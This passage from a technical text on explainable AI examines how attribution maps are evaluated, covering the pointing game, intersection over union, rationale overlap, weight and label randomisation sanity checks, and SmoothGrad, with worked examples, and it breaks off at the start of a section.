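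In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, revised April 2026), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues ask for a stricter condition called the statistical association property. A method must give non-zero importance only to inputs that are associated with the target. They argue that people already read highlighted inputs this way and act on them. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure changes with age. A good model will correct blood pressure for age. A doctor who knows that age has no bearing on the disease may see it highlighted and reject a model that is working properly. Similarly, a hiring model might give weight to an applicant's sex only to remove the effect of sex from its other inputs, and a regulator could mistake this for discrimination.

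These are real risks, but the condition describes the data, not the model. One can check whether an input is associated with the target before training any model. An explanation of $x_1 - x_2$ that left out $x_2$ would satisfy the condition and be badly wrong about the predictor. Anyone who trusted it and replaced $x_2$ with 0 would get the output $s + d$, whose average squared error is as large as that of always guessing 0. The condition also permits false explanations that highlight inputs the model ignores. If the target is $x_1$ and the model is $f = x_1$, the correlated input $x_2$ is associated with the target, so a map could highlight it. Haufe and colleagues accept this last point, since they call the property necessary but not sufficient.

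They also question what it means for a model to "use" an input like $x_2$. If someone edits the recorded value of $x_2$ and leaves $x_1$ alone, the output of $x_1 - x_2$ changes by the same amount. But if the patient's heart beats harder, both channels change together and the output stays the same. So the model uses the heartbeat channel to remove the heartbeat's effect from its output. An attribution score of −2 can't express this, and the doctor in the blood pressure example makes a mistake for the same reason. Highlighting age is faithful, because age does affect the calculation, but the doctor takes "important to the model" to mean "related to the disease". A sentence saying that the model uses age to adjust the blood pressure reading would prevent this mistake.

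The two sides mostly agree on the practical question, despite their different slogans. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know which ones the model uses, and that no single explanation will serve a developer, a doctor and a regulator. Chen and colleagues give much the same answer.

Recent work has made the demand for association more precise without ending the dispute. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, concede that looking at inputs one at a time is not enough. If two inputs are each −1 or 1 at random and the target is their product, neither input alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it. A strict association requirement would forbid highlighting either input. (The paper prints the example with the values 0 and 1, for which it doesn't work.)

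Martin and Haufe's alternative relies on knowing what causes what. In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood sugar test for diabetes. By their formula, a reading of 120 makes diabetes about 99% likely in someone who ate no carbohydrates and less than 1% likely in someone who ate an average amount. Conditional Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, which a reader could take to mean that breakfast protects against diabetes. Their version calculates each input's importance as though someone had set the other inputs rather than observed them. Breakfast then scores zero, and its help in interpreting the blood sugar reading counts towards blood sugar's importance.

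That account makes sense for diabetes but has an obvious gap when applied to a trained model, because the formula contains the target where other Shapley methods have the model's output. A model that subtracts the effect of breakfast uses breakfast, whatever score the method gives that input. The method also needs a diagram of the causal relations among the inputs, and Martin and Haufe did not apply it to images, where the same pixel can mean different things in different pictures. A few months later, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still described the choice between the interventional and conditional versions as "a source of controversy".

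For image classifiers, the difference between an input's role in the model and its association with the label matters most when people look for shortcuts. *Feature salience* (2026) uses the example of a watermark, which the network may use to guess the label if it appears mainly on photographs of one class. Even if the watermark is equally common in every class, the network may use it to correct for the way it alters the picture. An attribution map can highlight the watermark in both cases, so the map alone does not show how the network uses it. Counting how often the watermark appears in each class of the training data would show whether it could work as a shortcut.

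## Scoring maps against human annotations

A researcher can investigate a single watermark by hand, but comparing attribution methods over thousands of images requires a numerical score. One way to score a map is by how closely it matches a human annotation, which is a box, outline or set of words that people have marked as the evidence for a label. Different measures of this match can rank the same methods quite differently.

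### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced a simple score called the pointing game. They tell the attribution method which object to look for, say a sheep, and find the highest-scoring point on its map. If the point lies on a sheep that people have marked, it is a hit, and otherwise it is a miss. For each kind of object,

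$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}},$$

and the final score is the average over all kinds. Because the method is told what to look for, the score does not depend on whether the network would have labelled the picture correctly.

Zhang and colleagues played the game on two collections of photographs, VOC07 (4,952 test images with boxes around the objects) and COCO (40,137 images with outlines). They also reported results for a difficult subset, in which the object fills less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other kind of object is present. Their method, Excitation Backprop, starts at the class and passes importance back through the network's positive weights, layer by layer. A contrastive version subtracts the map for "not a sheep" from the map for "sheep", which leaves mainly the parts that set sheep apart. The table gives some of their results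 for the image network GoogleNet, in per cent.

| | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Excitation Backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

The top row shows the score from always pointing at the centre of the picture, which uses no information about the network but is correct for more than two thirds of VOC07. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an established attribution method, scored 68.1% on VOC07 with a different network, slightly below this baseline. A score of 70% or 80% therefore means little without the centre baseline's score on the same photographs.

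### Intersection over union

The pointing game looks at one point and ignores the rest of the map. Intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index, compares whole regions. If $A$ is the region the map highlights and $B$ is the region people marked,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. It is 0 if they don't overlap and 1 if they are identical. Researchers often count a map as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

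Suppose people have drawn a 100 × 100 pixel box around a goldfinch, and the network recognises the bird by its head alone. A faithful map highlights a 50 × 50 pixel square inside the box, so its IoU is 2,500/10,000 = 0.25 and it fails. A map that highlights a 140 × 140 pixel square, covering the whole box and a wide margin of leaves, has an IoU of 10,000/19,600 = 0.51 and passes.

Zhang and colleagues found the same effect when they drew boxes from their maps for about 50,000 ImageNet photographs and compared them with boxes drawn by people. The contrastive version of their method, which had won the pointing game, put the box in the wrong place for 57.0% of the photographs, the second-worst result of the seven methods compared. The plain version had the lowest error, 38.7%. They attribute this to the contrastive map usually highlighting only the most distinctive part of the object, which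 is enough for the pointing game but not for a box around the whole object. Neither the pointing game nor the box comparison shows which map better describes the network.

A map also has no edge, so researchers must choose how bright a pixel has to be to count as highlighted. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at a multiple of the map's average brightness, and for each method they chose the multiple that gave the best boxes on a separate set of photographs. For the pointing game, they chose which layer of the network to draw the map from in a similar way, and they blurred some of the competing maps because this slightly improved their scores. These steps are sensible if the goal is to find objects, but they mean that human annotations helped to decide what the maps look like before the final comparison with human annotations.

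One alternative is to divide the attribution inside the marked region by the total attribution. This needs no threshold, but it would give the faithful map of the goldfinch's head the same perfect score as a map of its tail.

### Marked words

For text, the annotation is a set of words. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that process English text, combines seven datasets in which people marked rationales, the passages that support each label.

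The usual measures of overlap are precision, the share of the highlighted words that people also marked, and recall, the share of the marked words that the explanation highlights. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose a film review contains the words "the acting is superb", and an annotator marks all four as evidence that the review is positive. A model that only counts words of praise would use only "superb". A faithful explanation of this model highlights that one word, so its precision is 1, its recall is ¼ and its F1 score is 0.4. An explanation that highlights the whole phrase gets an F1 score of 1, although three of the four words made no difference to the model.

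*ERASER* measures agreement with the annotators separately from faithfulness, and describes the measurement of faithfulness in particular as needing more research.

### The premise behind the scores

Overlap with an annotation is evidence of faithfulness only if the model uses what the annotator marked. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note that researchers assume it does when the model's predictions are accurate, although the model may be using valid evidence that the annotators did not think of.

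Human annotations also often fail to show what people consider evidence for a label. Some annotators are asked to mark that evidence, but many researchers reuse boxes and outlines drawn to show where an object is. A box around a goldfinch includes some of the branch, which nobody would call evidence for "goldfinch". If the network relies on the branch, a faithful map may highlight the part inside the box and be counted as a hit.

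If a network doesn't always use the object to label a photograph, the pointing game can score an unfaithful method above a faithful one. Suppose a network labels 100 photographs correctly, using the object in 70 and the background in 30, and that a map is right about the network if its top point lies on whichever of the two the network used. A perfectly faithful method points to the object 70 times and scores 70, while a method that always outlines the object scores 100 even though it is wrong about the network in 30 photographs.

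The table includes two more methods. One points to the object in every photograph where the network uses the object, but also in half of the 30 photographs where the network doesn't. The other points at random, in photographs where the object fills 40% of the picture.

| Method | Score in the pointing game | Photographs in which the map is right about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Points at random | 40 | 46 |
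| Perfectly faithful | 70 | 100 |
| Wrong about half of the background cases | 85 | 85 |
| Always outlines the object | 100 | 70 |

Higher scores go with better methods up to 70, but with worse methods between 70 and 100. Nobody can find this turning point from the scores alone, because it depends on how often the network uses the object, which is what the maps are supposed to show.

Even a score of exactly 70 would not prove that a method is faithful. A method could score 70 by pointing to the object in all 30 photographs where the network used the background and in 40 of the 70 where the network used the object. It would be right about the network only 40 times.

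Dembinsky and colleagues repeat a suggestion from earlier work to score only the photographs that the model labels correctly and with confidence. This removes some cases in which the model probably used something odd. It does not help here, because the network labelled all 100 photographs correctly, and a shortcut that works well also produces correct and confident answers.

### When the ranking can still be trusted

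None of this makes the scores useless, because most networks probably do use the object much of the time. Let $u$ be the share of photographs in which the network uses the object, under the same simplifying assumptions as before. In those photographs, a hit and a correct map are the same thing. In the remaining share, $1-u$, they are opposites. If method A scores higher than method B by a margin $D$, then the difference in how often they are right about the network is at least

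$$D - 2(1-u).$$

Method A is therefore certain to be the more faithful one only if $D$ is greater than $2(1-u)$. This requires a lead of more than 60 points when $u = 0.7$ and more than 10 points when $u = 0.95$.

On VOC07, the contrastive version of Excitation Backprop beat the gradient by 5.8 points. That lead guarantees a more faithful map only if GoogleNet uses the object in more than 97% of cases. At lower values of $u$, the lead may well still reflect a real difference in faithfulness, but it doesn't guarantee one. A real network can also use the object and the background together, which complicates the calculation.

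Some of Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that their networks did use cues outside the labelled object. When they asked for the sink in one photograph, the map pointed to the faucet. They listed this as a failure, saying that the network's attention "falsely focuses on the faucet" because faucets and sinks often appear together. The same happened with ski poles and skis. But if the network has learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, the map correctly shows what the network used, even though it is scored as a miss.

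Elsewhere in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues interpreted a surprising map the opposite way. They used a different network, trained to attach thousands of tags to photographs from the web, and made a map for "father" in a family picture. The map concentrated on the child. They concluded that the network's recognition of a father may depend on there being a child in the picture, which is a reasonable guess. The pointing game would have counted the map as a miss, since the child is not the father. The maps alone give no reason to treat this one as a discovery and the earlier one as a failure.

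Zhang and colleagues said that they wanted to explain a classifier's decisions and also to find objects, using networks that had never been trained on boxes or outlines. A map that points to the faucet fails at finding the object. But problems arise when others treat a score for this task as a measure of how well a method explains a network.

### How common such scoring is

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 papers that introduced a new way to explain a model, 33% supported it only with examples that looked convincing. Another 58% measured something, and 22% carried out a study with users. (Some papers did both.)

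Nauta and colleagues sorted the measurements by twelve properties of a good explanation. These include correctness, their word for faithfulness, and coherence, which means agreement with what people already know or believe and is close to plausibility. Coherence was one of the two properties that researchers measured most often. In 73 of the papers, they measured only one property, often coherence.

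The review also lists which tests each paper used, this time for all 361 papers that introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method. Of these, 62 (17%) compared explanations with an expected one, a category that includes the pointing game and intersection over union. Thirty-one removed or added parts of the input step by step to see how the output changed, and only five checked whether the explanation changed when the model's weights were randomised.

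Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 papers that proposed a measure of explanation quality, or a new variant of one, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Measures in the largest group, which come from 119 papers, compare explanations with a known or expected answer. The next largest group comes from 75 papers. In 69 of the 119 papers, the answer came from human annotations, and in the other 50 it came from artificial data that the researchers had designed so that they knew which features determined the label. The survey counted papers that proposed measures, so these figures don't show how often researchers used them.

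Both reviews warn against treating agreement with people as faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues give the example of a bad classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Dembinsky and colleagues accept comparison with artificial data as a test of fidelity, their term for faithfulness, whereas comparison with human annotations tests only plausibility.

Yet Dembinsky and colleagues keep plausibility as one of seven criteria for a good explanation. They define it as alignment with human expectations, including that "The model focuses on what a human would focus on". This expectation is about the model, and an explanation can't change what the model focuses on. If a network uses the snow in an image, a map can meet the expectation only by being wrong. The expectation also fits badly with their decision to leave out criteria such as fairness because these assess the model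 instead of the explanation. They advise putting fidelity first when in doubt, but tuning a method to do well on all seven criteria would still create an incentive to hide the snow.

### Experts as a yardstick

Better annotators do not remove the problem. Suppose a radiologist and a colleague independently outline the collapsed part of a lung in a set of X-rays, and their outlines have an average IoU of 0.6. The maps for a network that detects collapsed lungs reach only 0.3 against the radiologist's outlines. The colleague's higher score shows that a closer match was possible despite the vague boundary. The comparison also shows that a doctor should not use these maps to find the collapsed area.

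A low score doesn't show whether the network or the attribution method caused it. The network may detect a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it, in which case an accurate map would highlight the tube instead of the area the radiologist marked. The map may also be too coarse. On an image of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell of a 14 × 14 Grad-CAM map covers 16 × 16 pixels. If an abnormality measures 8 × 8 pixels and lies within one cell, a map that highlights exactly that cell has an IoU of 64/256 = 0.25. No other cell would score higher, but the map would still look far worse than the radiologist.

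The gap also comes from comparing where two radiologists and a machine locate the disease. The second radiologist knows nothing about the network, so agreement between the radiologists is not an upper limit on a map's faithfulness. If the network relies on the tube, a map that highlights only the tube could describe the network perfectly and still have an IoU of 0.

### Using the overlap to grade the model

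Comparing maps with human annotations makes sense if the purpose is to judge the model. A hospital may want a network that relies on the lung and not on the tube, and the radiologist's outline marks the region it should use. Maps that fall outside the outline then suggest a problem with the network. Nauta and colleagues excluded such papers from their count, including work on whether a model is "right for the right reasons", because they use explanations to study a model and do not evaluate the explanations.

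This use requires a map that is already known to be faithful, or at least a known error rate. Suppose the maps point to the background in a share $o$ of the photographs, and that the method names the wrong region in a share $e$ of cases, whichever region the network used. If $b$ is the share in which the network really used the background, then

$$o = b(1-e) + (1-b)e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \frac{o-e}{1-2e}.$$

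If 30 of 100 maps are background maps, the estimate of $b$ is 0.3 for a method that never errs, 0.25 for one that errs in 10% of cases, and 0 for one that errs in 30%. In the last case, all 30 background maps could be the method's mistakes.

Overlap with an annotation cannot give us $e$, because it measures the method's errors only if the network always uses the object. We have to get $e$ from models whose behaviour is known in advance. Nauta and colleagues describe an experiment along these lines, in which researchers planted misleading patterns in the training data and trained two models that did about equally well on one set of examples but not on another. The researchers then checked whether they could tell from the explanations which model was better. Because they had planted the patterns themselves, they knew what a good explanation should show without asking an annotator.

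## Convincing maps that do not depend on the model

Planting patterns takes work, and the results apply only to networks trained for the purpose. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed an easier check that works on any network and needs no annotations. If a map describes what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. They used two randomisation tests, replacing a network's weights with random numbers and training a network on shuffled labels.

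Several attribution maps for Inception v3, an ImageNet network, looked strikingly similar to an edge detector's drawings of the same three photographs, even though the edge detector doesn't use the network at all. The closest matches came from guided backpropagation and its variants. A viewer could easily take any of these pictures for an explanation, because the outlines lie on the object and often on details that seem relevant to the label.

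### Replacing the weights

The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, one group of layers after another, from the output down to the input. After each step, Adebayo and colleagues redrew the map for the same photograph and compared it with the original. Inception v3 took 17 steps, after which none of its training remained. The researchers ran the same test on small networks, some convolutional and some not, trained to classify digits from MNIST or clothes from Fashion MNIST, a similar dataset. Randomising only one layer at a time gave much the same results.

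They measured similarity in several ways. Spearman rank correlation is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They calculated it for both the signed scores and their absolute values. For photographs, they also used structural similarity (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two maps, and a comparison of the edges in each map. All the measures were close to 0 when they compared maps with pure noise.

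The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change on any network or dataset, however many layers were randomized. For example, Adebayo and colleagues used guided backpropagation on a network that estimates children's age from X-rays of their bones. The map for the trained network was almost indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights.

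Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several steps of randomisation, and the unsigned maps, which show only absolute values, stayed similar to the originals. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Integrated gradients therefore passes only if signed scores are compared. That comparison is fairer to the method because the signs carry meaning, but many people see only the unsigned maps.

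### Shuffling the labels

In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8, and trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. It could do this only by memorising the images, and it did no better than chance on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They ran this test on the small networks and the two collections of small pictures.

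They explain the reasoning with CT scans. If a map looked the same with randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not explain how the scans relate to the correct ones.

The gradient maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into separate patches. The guided backpropagation map changed visibly but still had positive scores across most of the digit. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input changed sign in many places but kept the digit's shape. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst might well mistake these maps for legitimate ones.

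The evidence from digits is weaker than it looks. Everything outside the digit in an MNIST picture is black, so a network that memorises the pictures can use little except the shape of the strokes, and a faithful map for that network might also highlight the digit. The signs of the scores, or which strokes the map emphasises, are better evidence about the method than whether the digit is visible.

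### How the photograph gets into the map

Gradient × input and integrated gradients with a black baseline both multiply by the input, so black pixels score 0, as they did on the killer whale. On MNIST, the map therefore has the shape of the digit for any network, trained or not. Adebayo and colleagues checked this by replacing the gradient with random numbers while keeping the image, and found that the structure of the image still dominated the result.

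A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose a fifth of the pixels in a picture are white (1) and the rest are black (0). We multiply the picture, pixel by pixel, by two independent sets of standard normal random numbers, which stand in for the gradients of two unrelated networks. The expected correlation between the two resulting maps is 0. If we take the absolute values of the maps, the correlation is about 0.58, only because both maps are black in the same places.

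Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the input, so its maps need another explanation. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) found one in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* by analysing a convolutional network with random weights. The network's first layer slides many small grids of weights, called filters, over the image. A filter fires on a patch of the image if the products of its weights and the patch's pixel values add up to a positive number. The last layer uses random weights to combine these responses into class scores. The argument has four steps.

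1. For each patch, guided backpropagation sends back only the filters that fired on it.
2. Filters that fire on a patch resemble it on average. Suppose a patch has two pixels with the values (1, 0). A random filter fires on it if its first weight is positive, whatever the second weight is. If the weights are standard normal, the filters that fire have an average of about (0.8, 0), which is the same pattern as the patch.
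3. The ordinary gradient multiplies each of these filters by a weight from the last layer. Half of those weights are negative, so the copies of the patch cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative ones, so the copies add up.
4. The same thing happens at every patch, and the photograph reappears whichever class the user asks about.

This works well when there are many more filters than pixels in a patch. For colour patches of 3 × 3 pixels, Nie and colleagues calculated that on the order of 1,000 filters would be enough for a close copy. With 256 larger filters and a photograph of a tabby cat, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat from a random network, while the gradient produced noise. A random network in which every unit is connected to the whole image produced a worse picture with 70,000 units than a random convolutional network did with 64 filters.

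The proof covers only random weights. For trained networks, Nie and colleagues relied on a looser argument and on experiments with VGG-16, an ImageNet network. Trained filters respond to edges and other patterns, so guided backpropagation returns only the patches that pass through them and loses much of the background. The researchers therefore call this partial recovery. Randomizing the weights of the last few layers left the map almost the same, but randomizing earlier layers changed it. Guided backpropagation therefore carries some information about what the early layers let through, which Adebayo and colleagues' verdict of "no change" leaves out.

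Guided backpropagation's map contains very little information about the model's answer. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but VGG-16 now labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but guided backpropagation's map hardly changed.

Even the plain gradient can trace edges in a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network that slides a single 3 × 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is

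$$\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl},$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. In a uniform part of the image, neighbouring ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge some are on and others off, so the gradient differs and the edge shows up in the map. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but did not prove it.

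### Edges and what people want to see

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) explain why an edge drawing did not strike viewers as an obviously bad explanation. They write that gradient-based methods "provided the answer we wanted to hear". These methods tend to emphasise edges, and edges attract human attention, so the maps agree with what people notice in a photograph whether or not they reflect anything in the model.

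Leavitt and Morcos cite research on human vision for the claim that edges attract attention, but they did not test whether people prefer attribution maps because of their edges. Viewers may also like an outline because it is on the object. Either way, a method can produce maps that people like by copying the photograph.

Leavitt and Morcos blame a wider habit of accepting intuitive explanations without stating what would count against them. They ask researchers to test falsifiable hypotheses, and give an example about neurons that respond to a particular feature. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to falsify. A stronger version predicts that disabling a neuron that responds to curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that the loss will be larger the more selective the neuron is. It also includes an alternative hypothesis,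 that the network represents curves by a combination of many neurons, in which case disabling the combination should reduce accuracy more than disabling single neurons.

One can test the goldfinch map from the first section in the same way. If the network uses foliage to recognise goldfinches, it should give lower scores to goldfinches photographed against a plain sky than to similar goldfinches among leaves. If it doesn't, the claim is wrong, even if the leaves are bright on the map.

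Leavitt and Morcos call intuition essential for building understanding and say that, other things being equal, an intuitive method is better than an unintuitive one. A striking map is a good reason to form a hypothesis about the network. But they advise researchers to be more suspicious the more convincing a map feels, and to compare it with a control such as an edge detector.

### Tasks that make a good method fail

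Yona and Greenfeld (2021) challenge the randomisation tests in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They accept that a method which ignores the model is useless for explaining it, but argue that the maps for a trained and a random network can also look alike because of the images used. In MNIST, the digit is the only thing in the picture, so a random network may respond to it, while a trained network uses it because it determines the label. An accurate method would highlight the digit in both cases and fail the test. Many ImageNet photographs, with one object in the centre, may have the same effect.

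The task is a statistical confounder because it determines both the pictures and what the trained network learns from them. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which a trained network and a random one should have different maps.

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whether a picture was complete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the addition. Both were right 99% of the time.
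- They put two ImageNet photographs into one picture, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the first group of classes, which included espresso, so the baboon was irrelevant. The network reached an accuracy of about 77%.

Guided backpropagation passed the test on all of these tasks, producing clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In the last two tasks, its maps for the trained networks also highlighted the relevant object. The plain gradient did the same, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.

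They present these results as example maps judged by eye, although here they knew what a correct map would show. The results also seem to conflict with Nie and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation hardly responds to the choice of class. A likely explanation is that the label in the espresso task never depended on baboons, so the network could learn to filter them out in its early layers, which guided backpropagation does reflect. In the first section's photograph of a cat and a dog, both animals were classes the network had to recognise, and the method drew both whichever one the user chose. If that is right, guided backpropagation can sometimes show what a network ignores completely, but it still does not reliably show why the network chose one class over another.

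### Noise, and layers that survive

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, object to using the weight test to rank methods. They noticed that its rankings differ from those of another common test, in which researchers blur the highest-scoring regions of a photograph one by one and record how quickly the network's confidence falls. On three ImageNet networks, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better in the blurring test than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. In the weight test, guided backpropagation did worse than all three.

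The blurring test is not neutral either. Blurring removes edges, so the test may favour any method that highlights them, and the comparison did not include an edge detector to check for this. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the test is imperfect because it uses altered photographs. Their two other arguments against the weight test are stronger.

One concerns noise. SSIM contains the factor

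$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance near 0, so the factor is near 0 and the maps count as very different. A procedure that ignored the network and printed fresh random dots every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradient maps are noisy, and some of their success in the test may come from that.

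The formula has the opposite effect on smooth maps. If $C$ is 0.01, the factor is about 0.005 for two unrelated patches that each have a variance of 1, but about 0.98 for two that are nearly flat, each with a variance of 0.0001. This may explain why Grad-CAM's maps in Adebayo and colleagues' test stayed as similar to the originals by SSIM as those of the two methods that failed, even though Grad-CAM passed overall. The researchers calculated SSIM in windows only five pixels wide, and Grad-CAM's soft blobs are almost flat at that scale.

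The other argument is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network working. Suppose the lower, unchanged layers compute $\phi(x)$ and the random layers above them compute $g(\phi(x))$. If $\phi$ does not depend on some pixel, the output cannot depend on it either, whatever $g$ is, so a faithful map must give that pixel a score of 0 both before and after randomisation. Features that produce strong activity in the lower layers also tend to stay important. Suppose one group of inputs to a neuron is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and random weights give the strong group a positive total. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the weak group then has at most about a 3% chance of matching that total.

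In some networks, randomising a layer barely changes the output. A ResNet, for example, has skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should then stay much the same, so a method could do better in the randomisation test only by becoming less faithful.

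This is a serious objection to comparing methods when only some layers have been randomised, but it is weaker once every layer is random. In the bone X-ray example, every layer was random and the two maps still matched.

### Repairing the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove these flaws. They randomise the layers from the input upwards, so that the strong activity in the lower layers is removed first, and they offer two new versions of the test.

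The first deals with noise by averaging the maps for 50 slightly altered copies of the photograph before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. This made the gradient methods look worse and hardly affected guided backpropagation, as Binder and colleagues would predict. But the gap in SSIM between the best and the worst method shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet. If averaging removes most of the noise, noise explains only a small part of the difference between methods.

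The second version drops the comparison of two pictures. It sorts a map's scores into bins and calculates their entropy $\xi$, which is low if most scores fall into a few bins and high if they spread evenly. The result is the relative rise in entropy after all the weights have become random:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{random network}) - \xi(\text{trained network})}{\xi(\text{trained network})}.$$

The assumption is that a random network's map should contain less information and so look more disordered. An edge detector would correctly score 0. But the entropy does not depend on where the scores are in the map. If randomisation moved every high score from the bird to the branch without changing the values, the result would also be 0, even though the map had changed completely.

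Hedström and colleagues tried this version on ten attribution methods, using ImageNet photographs, MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method was consistently best, and none produced maps that became as disordered as a purely random map. They conclude that all ten perform poorly in absolute terms. This conclusion assumes that maximum disorder is the ideal, but a faithful map of a random convolutional network might well have some structure, as the single-filter example suggests.

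### What a pass establishes

Researchers don't agree on how much a map has to change to pass. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a review, says that only two of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested fully passed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, also counts SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the photograph, as passing the weight test, though it notes that SmoothGrad's map turns into a noisy edge drawing as the weights become random.

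A clear pass on a randomisation test shows that the map depends on whatever the researchers randomised, which is the weights or, if they shuffled the labels, what the network learned from them. It does not show that the map is correct. If the scores of a perfectly faithful method were reversed, so that the most important pixel came last, the reversed maps would change exactly as much as the faithful ones when the weights changed. Their rank correlations would be identical, so they would pass just as well. A method that draws random dots would also pass, without depending on the network at all, unless the researchers first checked that it gives the same map twice for the same network.

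A failed test is more informative if researchers rule out other explanations by randomising every layer, using a picture with more than one object, and comparing signed scores if the method has them. If the map still stays the same, it cannot be evidence of what the network learned. It may reflect the network's design, since even an untrained convolutional network responds to images in a structured way. Adebayo and colleagues allow that such a map could be useful to someone studying the design.

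Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to choose between two methods that both pass. Used that way, the test applies to any tool meant to describe what a model has learned, including sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features. If the tool gives equally convincing results for a random network, those results are not evidence that the trained network has learned anything.

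## Visual noise as a fault of the method or a trace of the model

The gradient map passed the randomisation tests that guided backpropagation failed, but it looks worse. Bright specks cover the object and the background, in no pattern that a person can see. Researchers call this visual noise, and Smilkov and colleagues offered two explanations for it in 2017. The specks may be an accurate picture of the network, with seemingly random pixels central to its decision. Or the class score may fluctuate so sharply at very small scales that the gradient at any one point is a poor guide to a pixel's importance. The team could not rule out the first explanation, but they based their method, SmoothGrad, on the second.

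### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph, computes the gradient map, repeats this with fresh noise and averages the maps:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $n$ is the number of noisy copies and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

To show that gradients fluctuate, Smilkov and colleagues moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint to see. The network labelled every image correctly, but the gradient for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel changed a great deal, even as a fraction of the largest entry in the whole gradient. This is unsurprising in a network built from ReLUs, because a ReLU's slope jumps between 0 and 1.

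The demonstration does not show that the fluctuations are meaningless, and it used much less noise than SmoothGrad does. The noise along the path had a standard deviation of 0.01. For SmoothGrad, the researchers recommend easily visible noise, with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, which is ten to twenty times as much if those values run from 0 to 1.

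The SmoothGrad paper set the noise level by eye because it treated the numerical evaluation of maps as an unsolved problem. It found that using more than about 50 noisy copies of the image made little visible difference. To compare methods, it looked at "visual coherence", meaning that the highlights are on the object and not on the background. In a random sample of 200 photographs, SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients.

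This criterion can't be used to decide between the two explanations, because a method also scores better on it by removing specks the network really used. Smilkov and colleagues called their account a conjecture and acknowledged that the maps might become sharper for other reasons, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

### One function with two useful slopes

A function of one variable makes it easier to see what the averaging does:

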